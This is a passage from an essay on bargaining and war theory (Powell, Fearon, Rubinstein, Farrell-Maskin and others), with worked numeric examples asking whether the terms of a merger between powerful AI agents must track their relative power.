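When A holds 40, B gives up 8 units and keeps 52, well above the 32 it expects from war. When A holds 50, it cannot credibly threaten war despite its 60% chance of winning, because B knows that war is worth only 48 to A. The model supports the exit reading of the stability claim and contradicts the single-point reading. The parties renegotiate a settlement only if it lies outside the range, and they move it only to the nearest edge of the range. Similarly, parties to a long-term contract may revise it only when one of them could do better by leaving.

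This result depends on what A can do short of war. In the sabotage example, the agents could hurt each other while bargaining, so each could press for better terms, but in Powell's model, a state that refuses a demand simply keeps what it has.

Powell also assumes that any use of force leads directly to war. If A could instead seize some units and leave B to decide whether to fight over them, A could take 18 of B's 50 units. B would gain nothing by fighting, because the 32 units it had left would equal what it expects from war. A's share would rise to 68, although neither the odds nor the costs of war had changed. An even split is therefore secure only if A has to start the war to change it. Similarly, a parent that could quietly divert a merged successor's resources would be in a stronger position than one that had to attack it openly.

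### Hidden costs

War does occur in Powell's model when each state is unsure how much harm fighting would do to the other. A larger concession by the satisfied state makes an attack less likely but leaves that state with less if the other side accepts, so it often runs some risk of war to avoid giving up too much.

In Powell's main example, each side believes that the other's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from zero to the value of the whole territory. If g is the gap between A's chance of winning and A's current share of the territory, the probability of war is g − g² for gaps of up to one half and 25% for larger gaps. It is zero only when A's share equals its chance of winning.

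Suppose that A has a 60% chance of winning but holds only 40% of the territory. If B's own cost of war is below 0.6, B offers nothing and takes a 20% risk that A will attack. If B's cost is higher, it makes a concession that reduces the risk to an average of 10%. B's cost has a 60% chance of being below 0.6, so the overall probability of war is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16%. If A holds 50%, the probability is 9%, even though an even split would be safe if both sides knew the costs.

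This supports the view that terms have to match power exactly, but only if it is possible that a state could fight at no cost. Powell notes that if both sides' costs are known to exceed some minimum, war is impossible whenever the gap between terms and power is smaller than that minimum. If B knew that war would cost A at least 12 units, and A knew that it would cost B at least 8, every division between 48 and 68 would be safe again.

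The result also depends on the bargaining procedure. Powell contrasts his model with an earlier one by Fearon, in which one state makes a single final demand, the other must accept it or fight, and the probability of war doesn't depend on the balance of power. Some of the historical studies that Powell reviews found more wars when power was evenly balanced, others found fewer, and some found no clear relationship. He suggests that the findings conflict partly because the researchers didn't account for how the states had already divided the benefits.

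States could in principle avoid these wars by telling each other the truth, but Fearon points out that each has reasons not to. A state that exaggerates its strength may get a better deal, and one that reveals its plans may lose its advantage in battle. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan and refused to compromise. Japan's chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put his country's chances at about even. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced how good its army was, and explaining how it planned to win might have made winning harder. Superintelligent agents might be able to verify each other's capabilities, which would remove this cause of war, but their power could still change after they had agreed.

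### When power is about to shift

Suppose A and B divide 100 units every year for a century. A's chance of winning a war is 60% in the first year and higher in the other 99. Either can start a war at any time. The winner keeps everything from then on, but war damage reduces output to 80 units a year. For simplicity, both agents value every year equally.

If B attacks at once, it can expect 0.4 × 80 = 32 units a year, or 3,200 over the century, and A can expect 4,800. Both would prefer a permanent 58-42 division, which would give A 5,800 and B 4,200. But once A has grown stronger, it can reopen the terms.

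To keep the peace, A can let B have all 100 units in the first year. After that, A can't credibly promise to accept less than it could get by fighting. The table shows the most B could get by waiting.

| A's later chance of winning | War is later worth to A, per year | Most B could keep, per year | Most B could get over the century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56 | 44 | 4,456 |
| 80% | 64 | 36 | 3,664 |
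| 90% | 72 | 28 | 2,872 |

If A's chance will rise to 90%, the most A can credibly offer B is worth less than the 3,200 B expects from war. B therefore attacks, even though both agents know the odds and would have preferred the 58-42 deal. The same happens whenever A's later chance is above about 86%.

The table assumes that A, once it is stronger, takes only enough to match its war payoff. In Fearon's version, the rising state sets the terms in every period and the other can only accept or fight, so A would leave B with no more than B's war payoff. If A's chance of winning rose to just 61%, B could expect 31.2 units a year after the first, or at most 3,189 over the century, so B would attack. The smallest shift that makes war certain therefore ranges from about one percentage point to about 26, depending on who sets the later terms.

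Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the terms it will later have to accept in peacetime, not because it expects the other side to attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing strength partly for this reason, since a stronger Russia could pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans whether or not it ever attacked. The rising side may want to limit or give away some of its new strength to avoid a preventive war.

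Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Each side can secure some amount for itself from now on, whatever the other does. The bargaining surplus is what remains of the total after subtracting both amounts. If one side's secure amount is about to rise by more than the surplus, no efficient equilibrium exists. In the example, the century is worth 10,000 units and war secures 4,800 for A and 3,200 for B, leaving a surplus of 2,000. With a 90% chance of winning, A could secure 72 × 99 = 7,128 units from the second year onwards, 2,328 more than it can secure now. This increase exceeds the surplus, so there is war. With an 80% chance, the increase would be 1,536 and the agents could still avoid war.

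Powell also shows why the folk theorem gave a more hopeful result. In a repeated game, the players face the same situation in every period, so what they can secure never jumps and his condition never holds. Efficient equilibria therefore exist if the players are patient enough. Two AIs whose relative strength stays the same are playing such a game, but two that are rapidly improving themselves may not be.

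The breakdown can take forms other than war. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars, and in the political scientist Rui de Figueiredo's model of two parties that alternate in power. A party that rarely wins may use its brief time in office to make its policies hard to change, even though this also prevents useful adjustments later. A parent that expected to lose influence over a successor might similarly insist on rigid rules, even if they left both parents somewhat worse off.

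How much this matters depends on how fast power shifts. In earlier work, Powell suggested that differences in economic growth between states are too small to cause war in this way, though he also thought it very hard to choose realistic numbers for such simple models. Advanced AI could shift power much faster. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. The essay *Freeing Thucydides* is more optimistic. It guesses, without much confidence, that sufficiently powerful AIs could construct deals that leaders would prefer both to pre-emptive war and to being decisively outgunned within months, and that AIs might end up enforcing the rules. A merger could be one such deal if it left neither parent with a separate force to build up.

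### Surprise attacks and the cost of guarding against them

A large advantage from striking first can have the same effect as a shift in power. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to a gunfight. They can't solve it by threatening to retaliate later, because a successful ambush kills the person who would retaliate. The even split in the earlier repeated game depended on B surviving a seizure and punishing A for it.

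In the war over 100 units, suppose that attacking first raises either agent's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. A can then expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 units from a surprise attack, and B can expect 0.5 × 80 = 40. To prevent both attacks, A's share has to be between 56 and 60. If the advantage is 12.5 points, a surprise attack is worth 58 to A and 42 to B, so only a 58-42 division, which is also the Nash solution, prevents both attacks. In this example, the single-point reading is correct only when the advantage is exactly 12.5 points. With an advantage of 15 points, attacking first is worth 60 to A and 44 to B, and no division of 100 units prevents both attacks.

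Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been this extreme between states. European leaders in 1914 seem to have greatly exaggerated the benefits of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for some time. He thinks such advantages more likely narrow the bargaining range and make other causes of war more dangerous.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds the cost of staying armed. Suppose A and B must each spend 15 units a year on defence to deter an attack, and the winner of a war could stop spending. The 58-42 division would then be worth only 43 to A and 27 to B, while war would be worth 48 and 32. Changing the shares wouldn't help, because only 70 units would be left and the agents need at least 80 between them to prefer peace. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union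 indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. Two AIs that could verifiably disarm, or merge, would avoid both the 20-unit loss from war and the 30 units of defence spending.

### Rolling a die instead of fighting

Fearon treated indivisible issues as a possible third cause of war, alongside private information and commitment problems. If only one prince can sit on a throne, there may be no compromise that both sides prefer to fighting. Powell replies that both sides would always prefer a lottery with the same odds as the war. He compares this with binding arbitration, which both sides prefer to an expensive lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. The obstacle is therefore also a commitment problem, because the loser of the lottery could still go to war.

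Wei Dai gives an example in which the lottery isn't binding. One country has a 90% chance of conquering another, and a war would cost each of them a trillion dollars. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die, with the weaker country keeping its independence on one number out of ten. But if the stronger country loses the roll, it can attack anyway, with the same 90% chance of success. The weaker country's chance of being conquered is then 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.99, so agreeing to the roll cuts its chance of staying independent from 10% to 1%.

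The weaker country could instead agree to a takeover if it is compensated for the 10% chance it is giving up. But once the stronger country was in control, it could take the compensation back. The weaker parent in a merger faces the same risk if it hands over its resources in exchange for a weight in the successor's utility function while the stronger parent can still rewrite that function. Even if the weight matched the balance of power at the time of the merger, the weaker parent would have no way to defend it afterwards.

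### When holdings are themselves power

In Powell's 1996 model, the terms of a settlement don't affect who would win a war. In reality, territory and resources often do. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, a main reason was that the Finns didn't trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. The refusal led to the Winter War.

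In Fearon's later model of this problem, as Powell describes it, one side makes a new demand in every round, and the other can accept or fight. If small concessions shift the odds of winning only slightly, the two never fight. In each round, the side making the demands asks for the most that the other would give up rather than fight.

Suppose that A and B each hold 50 units and that each side's chance of winning a war always equals its share. Both value each round 90% as much as the one before, so owning all 100 units forever is worth 1,000, and a war would reduce B's payoff by 200. B's expected payoff from war is then 500 − 200 = 300. If A demands 2 units, B can give them up and keep 48 for this round. In the next round, war would be worth 480 − 200 = 280 to B, or 252 when discounted to the present. Since 48 + 252 = 300, B is just willing to agree. The same reasoning applies each time A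 demands 2 more units. After 15 rounds, A holds 80 units and B expects nothing from a war, so A can take the rest at once, even though every division up to that point matched the balance of power.

War can break out in this model if one concession, such as a mountain pass, causes a sudden jump in the odds of winning. Powell calculates how large the jump has to be if war permanently destroys a fraction of the benefits. When war destroys 20%, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points, so most small concessions would lead to further demands but not to war.

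Adding a third agent makes settlements even less secure, because two agents can combine against one. Take a simple case in which each agent's power equals its holdings and any group can seize the holdings of a weaker group without loss. If three or more agents own anything, the others together own more than the smallest one, so they can take everything it has. If only two agents own anything and their shares are unequal, the larger owner can take the smaller one's share. The only secure divisions are those in which one agent owns everything or two own half each.

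Foresight can protect a few more divisions. Suppose A holds 50 units and B and C hold 25 each. If A robbed C, it would have 75 units and could rob B next, so B has a reason to defend C, and together they are as strong as A. B also has a reason to refuse if A offers to split C's holdings, because any share of them would leave A with more than half of the total.

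## The case that outside options limit the terms without setting them

In Powell's model, a state gets a larger share only if it would rather fight than keep its present one, and then it gets just enough to make it prefer not to fight. Economists have found a similar pattern in bargaining over wages and prices, where either side can take its business elsewhere. According to the outside option principle, an outside option changes the terms only if it is worth more than its owner would get by staying. If the principle applies to mergers, an agent could become considerably more powerful without being able to demand a better deal.

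### Taking turns to make offers

The principle comes from models in which bargaining takes time. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982), two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. The other player can accept, which ends the game, or refuse and make the next proposal. Neither can commit to a final offer, so a threat counts only if the player making it would want to carry it out when the time came.

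Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, they get nothing until they agree, and each round of delay makes any share worth 10% less to both of them. The proposer should offer the other player exactly what refusing would be worth. If x is the proposer's share, a player who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth 0.9x now. So 100 − x = 0.9x, which gives the first proposer about 52.6 units and the other player about 47.4, and they agree at once. As the delay between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and the division approaches 50-50.

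The economists Avner Shaked and John Sutton gave a short proof that there is no other equilibrium. Let M be the most that a proposer could get in any equilibrium, and m the least. A player who refuses can't expect more than 0.9M, so the proposer can get at least 100 − 0.9M. A player who refuses can count on at least 0.9m, so the proposer can't get more than 100 − 0.9m. The gap between M and m is therefore no more than 0.9 times itself, which is possible only if the gap is zero.

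The split in this model depends on patience. If B discounts the future at twice A's rate, A gets about two-thirds of the units when offers follow each other quickly. If each player instead loses a fixed amount each round, and A makes the first proposal, A gets everything as long as its loss per round is even slightly smaller than B's.

The prediction of a single division also depends on the players being able to divide the prize finely enough. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, point out that if the players can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and a round of delay reduces its value by less than 1%, any division can be an equilibrium. They think delay usually matters more than the smallest unit of money, but that might not be true for AIs that could exchange millions of offers a second.

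### When a better alternative matters

Now suppose A can leave after refusing an offer and collect an outside option, while B has none. If A's option is worth 30 units, nothing changes. A can threaten to leave unless B offers 65, but after refusing B's offer it can have 30 by leaving or about 50 by staying. It would stay, so B can ignore the threat. If the option is worth 60, A would leave rather than take 50. B then offers 60, which is just enough to keep A, and gets 40 instead of nothing.

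Using the outside option as the disagreement point in Nash's formula would give a very different answer. With an option of 30, A would receive 30 units plus half of the remaining 70, or 65 in total.

| A's outside option | A's share if it can leave | A's share if the option is the disagreement point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 50 | 65 |
| 45 | 50 | 72.5 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 |

The difference matters for the war over 100 units, where fighting has so far been the only alternative to a deal. If the agents can also keep talking while the prize goes unused, war happens only if one of them chooses it, which makes it an outside option.

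| A's chance of winning | War is worth to A | A's share if war is the disagreement point | A's share if war is an outside option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 60% | 48 | 58 | 50 |
| 70% | 56 | 66 | 56 |
| 80% | 64 | 74 | 64 |

Suppose two equally patient agents, A and B, are dividing 100 units, and a war would destroy 20 and leave the rest to the winner. With a 60% chance of winning, A expects only 48 units from war, so the two settle on 50-50. A's military advantage doesn't change the terms until its chance of winning passes 62.5%, the point at which it expects 50 units from war. Even then, A gets only what it could expect from war, while B gets what it could expect from war plus all 20 units saved by peace.

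### Walking out, breaking down and waiting

Neither way of treating the alternative is always right. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compared impatience with the fear that talks will break down as reasons to reach an agreement. As either pressure becomes very small, the outcome approaches a Nash bargaining solution, but the appropriate disagreement point differs between the two.

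In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues distinguish three ways players can fail to agree: one of them walks out, an outside event interrupts the talks, or the talks go on forever. The payoffs from walking out only limit the terms. The payoffs from an interruption and from endless talks determine the disagreement point, with their relative weights depending on how likely an interruption is and how impatient the players are.

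Suppose the war over 100 units can also begin by accident. Let λ be the chance of an accidental war per year and ρ the rate at which both agents discount the future. If the agents get nothing during an impasse, the disagreement point is the pair of war payoffs, (48, 32), multiplied by λ/(λ + ρ). Splitting the rest equally gives A a share of 50 + 8λ/(λ + ρ).

If the agents discount the future at 1% a year and the risk of accidental war is 0.1% a year, A gets about 51 units. If the discount rate is 0.1% and the risk is 1%, A gets about 57, almost as much as if war were the only alternative. Patience therefore moves the terms away from 50-50 if there is any risk of accidental war. Agents that planned for billions of years would discount the future very little, so even a remote risk could move the terms close to 58-42.

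If the agents harm each other during the talks, as in the sabotage example, that also changes the disagreement point. An agent that can do such harm is therefore in a stronger position than one that can only leave.

The rules about when a player can leave also matter. In the model above, A can leave only after refusing an offer from B, so B always has a last chance to keep A from leaving. The survey likens this to face-to-face bargaining. Shaked studied the case in which a player can leave after the other has refused its offer, as when dealers make quick, binding deals over the telephone. He found some equilibria in which players believe the threat "this is my final offer" and others in which they don't. Two AIs exchanging binding messages might be closer to the telephone case. The survey also describes as worrying the strikingly different conclusions about outside options that John Harsanyi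 and Reinhard Selten reached with another model.

### What people do in experiments

In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the principle on human bargainers by comparing two predictions. "Split-the-difference" follows the conventional practice of using outside options as disagreement payoffs, so each player receives its outside option plus half of what is left. Under "deal-me-out", an outside option makes no difference unless its owner would otherwise leave. The results favoured deal-me-out.

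People also like equal splits, which complicates the test. When A's option is worth 30 out of 100, both deal-me-out and simple fairness suggest 50-50. An option worth 60 is more informative, because A would do better by taking it than by accepting an equal split. In that case, deal-me-out predicts that A gets 60, and split-the-difference predicts 80.

A later experiment, reported in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993), varied the outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that the game would end early and the player who moved first. The results largely contradicted the game-theoretic predictions, and the players often wasted part of what they could have shared. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. The predictions still had some value, since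 behaviour differed more between games when the theory predicted larger differences.

*The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) considered whether people ignore their bargaining position because the experimenter gave it to them. Subjects mostly had to earn their disagreement payoffs. In about a quarter of cases, one player's disagreement payoff was more than half of the total, so that player would have lost by accepting an equal split. Even so, subjects responded less to their bargaining positions than theory predicts.

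Bargainers can also lose a deal because they have to act at the same time. *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities* (Binmore, Proulx and colleagues, 1995) studies a game in which one player claims a share while the other either makes a claim or opts out. If the second player opts out, the first gets nothing and has no chance to make a better offer. A second player with an outside option worth 60 would opt out if it expected the first to claim more than 40, even if the first would have settled for less.

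These experiments are better evidence about people than about superintelligent agents, which might not care about equal splits. But they show that even a simple outside option can lead to mistakes that lower payoffs when one party misjudges what the other will accept.

### Contracts that either side can leave

The alternating-offers model ends when the players agree. A merger that either parent could leave would be more like a job, where the employer and the worker can reconsider whenever their alternatives change. *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988) models a firm and a worker who can each break their contract at no cost and trade instead at the current market wage, which varies at random. The firm cares only about its average profit, but the worker dislikes risk and so prefers a steady income.

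In the best self-enforcing contract, each possible market wage has a range of acceptable contract wages around it. The contract wage stays the same while it is inside the current range. If the market wage moves far enough that the contract wage falls outside the new range, the contract wage changes by the smallest amount that brings it back inside.

As a simplified example, suppose A and B share 100 units in every period, and either can leave for good. We can measure each agent's outside option by the fixed number of units per period that it would value as much as leaving.

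| Period | A's outside option | B's outside option | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 35 | 45 |
| 2 | 40 | 35 | 45 |
| 3 | 52 | 35 | 52 |
| 4 | 30 | 35 | 52 |
| 5 | 30 | 60 | 40 |

A's improved option in period 2 makes no difference, because A still does better by staying. In period 3 A would otherwise leave, so its share rises to 52. When its option falls again in period 4, its share stays at 52, because B has no alternative better than the 48 it receives. B gets better terms in period 5, when it could leave for 60. The agents have the same alternatives in periods 1 and 4 but divide the units differently, so we can't work out the terms from their current alternatives alone.

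In the full model, A compares leaving with everything it expects from the contract, not just with its current share. If A expects further raises, a share slightly below 52 might be enough to keep it from leaving.

Thomas and Worrall (2007), in *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market*, explain why the wage shouldn't fall just because the worker's alternatives have become worse. Suppose the worker's utility is the square root of the wage, and a contract pays 100 this year and 64 next year, giving utilities of 10 and 8. Without discounting, paying 81 in both years would give the worker the same total utility, 9 plus 9, and save the firm 2 units. So if the firm isn't about to leave, an efficient contract doesn't cut the wage. For a similar reason, it raises the wage only when the worker would otherwise quit.

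The economist Narayana Kocherlakota studied a similar problem in 1996, with two people who dislike risk and whose incomes fluctuate. They can insure each other, but either can stop sharing and live on their own income. When one has an unusually high income and is tempted to leave, the other gives that person a larger share of their combined consumption. That person keeps the larger share until the other is tempted to leave.

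Two agents that valued resources linearly wouldn't care whether their shares were steady, so this argument wouldn't apply to them. But terms can also stay the same for another reason. In 1993, the economists Bentley MacLeod and James Malcomson analysed contracts that set a price and stay in force unless both parties agree to change it. If one party wants a better price, the other can insist on the old one. A party can force a change only when it would do better elsewhere, and the new price then only matches that alternative. A merged successor that kept its original goals unless both parents approved a change would be protected in the same way.

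A higher cost of leaving widens the range of terms that can last. In Thomas and Worrall's general model, a contract has to give each party at least its outside option minus the cost of leaving. If A would lose 10 units per period recovering its resources from the successor, an outside option of 52 is worth only 42 to it. That is less than its current share of 45, so its share stays the same. If leaving is impossible, the original terms never have to change in this model. If leaving is free and the two outside options add up to more than 100, no division can keep both agents, so the contract ends.

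These models support the exit reading of the stability claim, even though no court enforces the contracts. They contradict the shifting-power reading, because the terms change only when a shift in power would otherwise make someone leave, and they don't change back when power shifts back.

### Wages after good times

Labour markets are a real test, since workers can usually quit and their alternatives improve when unemployment falls. Suppose a firm hires a worker when unemployment is 8%, and unemployment then falls to 4% and returns to 8%. If wages followed the current market, the worker's pay would fall back to that of a new recruit. If a contract bound both the worker and the firm, the fall in unemployment would not have changed the worker's pay. But if the firm is bound and the worker is free to leave, the worker should still be earning the wage the firm had to pay to keep them when unemployment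 was 4%.

The economists Paul Beaudry and John DiNardo compared these three possibilities in 1991, using American data. They found that the lowest unemployment rate since a worker took the job predicted the worker's current wage better than either the current rate or the rate at the time of hiring. We would expect this if firms raise pay in good times to keep workers and leave it there afterwards.

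By 2007, Thomas and Worrall considered the evidence generally very supportive of models in which workers can leave but firms are committed. They also pointed out that workers' hours rise and fall with productivity much more than their real wages do, which is hard to explain if firms and workers continually renegotiate. They cited the economist Robert Shimer's argument that standard models of job search with Nash bargaining make wages too flexible to account for the large swings in unemployment and vacancies.

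In 2013 Marcus Hagedorn and Iourii Manovskii offered a different explanation for Beaudry and DiNardo's result. In good times workers receive more job offers, so those who stay in a job through a boom tend to be especially well suited to it. When Hagedorn and Manovskii allowed for this, past unemployment no longer helped explain current wages. The wage data therefore fit the theory of sticky contracts but don't prove it.

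### When two agents can leave together

With three agents, the alternating-offers model no longer has a single equilibrium. In an example by Shaked, any division can be an equilibrium if a share received in the next round is worth at least half as much as the same share now. An agent who proposes taking more than expected must offer less than half to at least one of the others. The agent offered less than half refuses, because everyone now expects it to receive the whole prize in the next round, which is worth at least half the prize now.

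Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, extend Nash's approach to groups in which some of the members could leave together. Like Nash's, their solution maximises the product of the agents' gains over their disagreement payoffs, which are what each agent gets by doing nothing. What a coalition could get by leaving serves only to rule out agreements that would make every member of that coalition worse off than leaving.

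Suppose A, B and C are dividing 100 units and each would get nothing on its own. Without other threats, they get 33.3 each. If A's disagreement payoff rises to 30, the agents split the other 70 equally, so A gets 53.3 and the others get 23.3 each. If instead A and B could secure 60 units by leaving together, the equal split stays the same, because it already gives them 66.7. If they could secure 80 and divide them in any way they liked, A and B would get 40 each and C would get 20.

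Most of the conditions behind this result are adapted from Nash's. The new one applies when a rule ranks two agreements as equally good. It must then be possible to multiply each player's payoffs in both agreements by some factor greater than one and have the first agreement still satisfy the rule. This must hold whichever of the two we call the first.

Vohra and Ray give the example of agreements worth (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4) to three players. Suppose a rule subtracts 1 from the payoffs of players 1 and 2 because of what they could do together. The products of the adjusted payoffs are then 2 × 2 × 1 and 1 × 1 × 4, so the agreements tie. If all the original payoffs double, the products become 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 and 3 × 3 × 8 = 72. Multiplying the payoffs by any other factor above 1 also favours the second agreement, so the new condition excludes the rule. Vohra and Ray think the condition is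 natural and weak, but they show that none of their other conditions excludes a rule of this kind.

They then ask which threats are credible. They assume that a coalition that leaves would divide what it gets using the same bargaining solution as the whole group. In the example, A and B would each get 40 of their 80 units. If A already has 40, it has no reason to leave with B, so the group can keep both by giving 40 to just one of them. The solution is now 40-30-30 or 30-40-30, although A and B are in identical positions.

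B could upset the first of these by offering A 41 units and keeping 39, if it could bind itself to that offer. Vohra and Ray's assumption rules this out. They describe the ethic behind their symmetric solution as moving as close to equality as possible without causing some coalition to leave. Power limits how equal the terms can be, but the agents don't otherwise try to make the terms reflect power.

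Vohra and Ray prove that an efficient solution for the whole group exists if payoffs are transferable, merging never reduces the total, a coalition's actions don't affect outsiders, and the bargaining weights meet a mild condition. Such a solution may not exist if outsiders benefit from what a coalition does. In one of their examples, three countries decide how much to reduce pollution. In the simplest version, a reduction of z benefits every country by z and costs the country that makes it z³/3.

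| Agreement | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| All three cooperate | 3.46 | None outside |
| Two cooperate | 2.89 | 3.50 |
| None cooperate | No members | 2.67 |

If one country leaves, the other two still do better by working together, so the country that left can benefit from their efforts while doing less itself. Each of the three would get 3.50 by being the one to leave, and full cooperation doesn't produce enough to give all of them that much. So two countries cooperate and the third stays out, even though the three could sign binding agreements and pay each other any amount. Similarly, a third AI might refuse to join a merger that protected everyone from a common danger, because it would get the protection anyway.

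## What renegotiation-proofness rules out in repeated games

A party to a wage contract can reopen the terms by threatening to leave, but an agreement can also fail because both parties want to drop the punishment that enforces it. In the repeated version of the war over 100 units, B threatens endless war to deter A from seizing 90 units, but both agents would want to call that war off. If A expects them to return to a 50-50 split instead, the threat doesn't deter it.

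Game theorists call an equilibrium renegotiation-proof if it doesn't depend on threats that both players would want to cancel. The usual definitions depend only on whether both players could do better by switching to another credible plan, not on the players' relative power. They allow some very lopsided agreements between equally powerful players, though someone who believes the stability claim might expect renegotiation-proof terms to match power.

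### Punishments that both sides want to cancel

The lecture notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006) show what renegotiation can destroy with an example in which two players play the same game twice. In each round, they get 4 each if both cooperate, but a player who cheats while the other cooperates gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. A single round has two equilibria, one worth 3 to each player and one worth 1 to each.

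The players could agree to cooperate in the first round, then play the 3-3 equilibrium if nobody cheated and the 1-1 equilibrium if somebody did. A player who cheats gains 1 in the first round but then loses 2, so neither cheats. The threat is credible in the usual sense, because a player who expects the other to play its part in the 1-1 equilibrium can't do better by playing anything else.

If the players can talk between the rounds, they can agree to drop the punishment after someone has cheated, since both prefer 3 to 1. Cheating therefore goes unpunished, and the players can't sustain cooperation in the first round. The best they can do is take 3 in both rounds, so being able to renegotiate reduces each player's total from 7 to 6.

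Economists often assume that players will settle on one of the better equilibria because they can talk before the game begins. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that this assumption is inconsistent with expecting players to carry out a mutually harmful punishment later. If players can negotiate an efficient agreement at the start, they should also be able to negotiate one after someone cheats.

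### Weak and strong versions

Farrell and Maskin start from subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no player would ever want to back out of a threat on its own. They add a condition about what the players would do together. It applies to the continuation equilibria, the parts of an equilibrium left to play after a given history.

An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuation equilibria is strictly better for both agents than another. A plan that leads to 50-50 after good behaviour and to war payoffs of 48 and 32 after a seizure fails, since both agents would rather go back to 50-50. A plan that leads to 40 for A and 60 for B after A's seizure passes, because B would refuse to return to 50-50. Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently arrived at the same definition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games* and called it internal consistency.

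The weak version is easy to satisfy. If Ray's two players met forever and always played the 1-1 equilibrium, their plan would be weakly renegotiation-proof, because none of its continuations is better for both players than another. The strong version rules this plan out, because both players would do better by always playing the 3-3 equilibrium. An equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if it is weakly renegotiation-proof and no other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is strictly better for both players than any of its continuations.

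Under both definitions, past play can affect which player does well from now on. If A has cheated, the players can move to a plan that is worse for A and better for B. But whatever happened earlier, they won't accept a plan that is worse for both of them than another plan they know of. The players have no binding contracts here (renegotiating those raises different questions), so the agreement has to be self-enforcing at every stage.

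### A punishment the victim wants to carry out

Farrell and Maskin's first theorem describes which payoffs patient players can get in a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Let v₁ and v₂ be the average payoffs that the players have agreed on, each above the player's minimax payoff. To deter player i from cheating, the players need a pair of actions aⁱ to use as a punishment. Let gⱼ(aⁱ) be what the other player, j, gets in each round of the punishment. Let cᵢ(aⁱ) be the most that player i could get in such a round by ignoring its own part and doing whatever suits it best. The punishments have to satisfy two conditions for each player:

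- cᵢ(aⁱ) < vᵢ, so the cheater can't get as much by resisting the punishment as it would get under the agreement.
- gⱼ(aⁱ) ≥ vⱼ, so the player carrying out the punishment gets at least as much as it would under the agreement.

If such actions exist for both players, and the players are patient enough, they can sustain the agreement. The conditions are also nearly necessary. If v₁ and v₂ are weakly renegotiation-proof at any level of patience, some punishments must satisfy the same conditions with "no more than" in place of "less than" in the first.

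The equilibrium works as follows:

1. The players start by following the agreement.
2. If player i cheats, they play aⁱ for a fixed number of rounds, t, and then return to the agreement.
3. If player i resists during its punishment, the t rounds start again.
4. If player j fails to carry out the punishment, player i is free and player j's own punishment begins.

The punishment has to last long enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. If Mᵢ is the most player i can get in a single round, t has to be large enough that Mᵢ + t × gᵢ(aⁱ) is less than (t + 1) × vᵢ. The left side is what player i gets by cheating once and then being punished for t rounds, and the right side is what it would have got by not cheating over the same t + 1 rounds.

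Player i accepts the punishment because resisting only postpones the return to the agreement, which by the first condition is better for player i than endless resistance. This incentive depends on player i's patience, because the return comes later. Player i would prefer to renegotiate, but by the second condition it can offer nothing that player j prefers to continuing the punishment.

### A lopsided deal between equals

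The theorem has a consequence for the prisoner's dilemma. In Farrell and Maskin's version, each player gets 2 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 3.

Suppose first that the players have agreed to cooperate in every round. If A cheats, it has to cooperate in the next round while B defects. A gains 1 by cheating and then loses 3, since it gets −1 in the next round instead of 2. B gets 3 during the punishment, so it is willing to punish A. The plan works as long as each player values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. Threatening never to cooperate again, which would hurt both players, requires the same patience. The economist Eric van Damme had shown that the players in this game don't need to be more patient when they can renegotiate, which Farrell and Maskin describe as unusual.

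The same kind of punishment can support a very unequal agreement. Suppose that in every 30 rounds, both players cooperate in 11 and only A cooperates in the other 19, with the two kinds of round spread evenly. A earns a total of 22 − 19 = 3, or 0.1 per round, and B earns 22 + 57 = 79, or about 2.63 per round.

When both are supposed to cooperate, A could cheat and get 3. It would then have to cooperate alone for three rounds at −1 each, so its total over the four rounds would be 0, compared with an average of 0.4 under the agreement. If A refused the punishment and defected, it would get 0 in that round and the three rounds would start again. If A is very patient, it does better to accept the punishment and return to its average of 0.1 per round. B gets 3 per round during the punishment, more than its usual 2.63.

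This agreement is also strongly renegotiation-proof. Every outcome it uses, both during cooperation and during A's punishment, lies on the line between (2, 2) and (−1, 3). Neither player can gain on that line without the other losing, and no other plan could be better for both. Farrell and Maskin show that every efficient agreement that gives each player more than zero is strongly renegotiation-proof.

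The two players are equally powerful by any ordinary measure, since they have the same options and each can guarantee itself 0 but no more. Nash's theory of threats would give them 2 each, because the game is symmetric. Renegotiation-proofness does not move them from (0.1, 2.63) towards (2, 2), because B would be worse off there.

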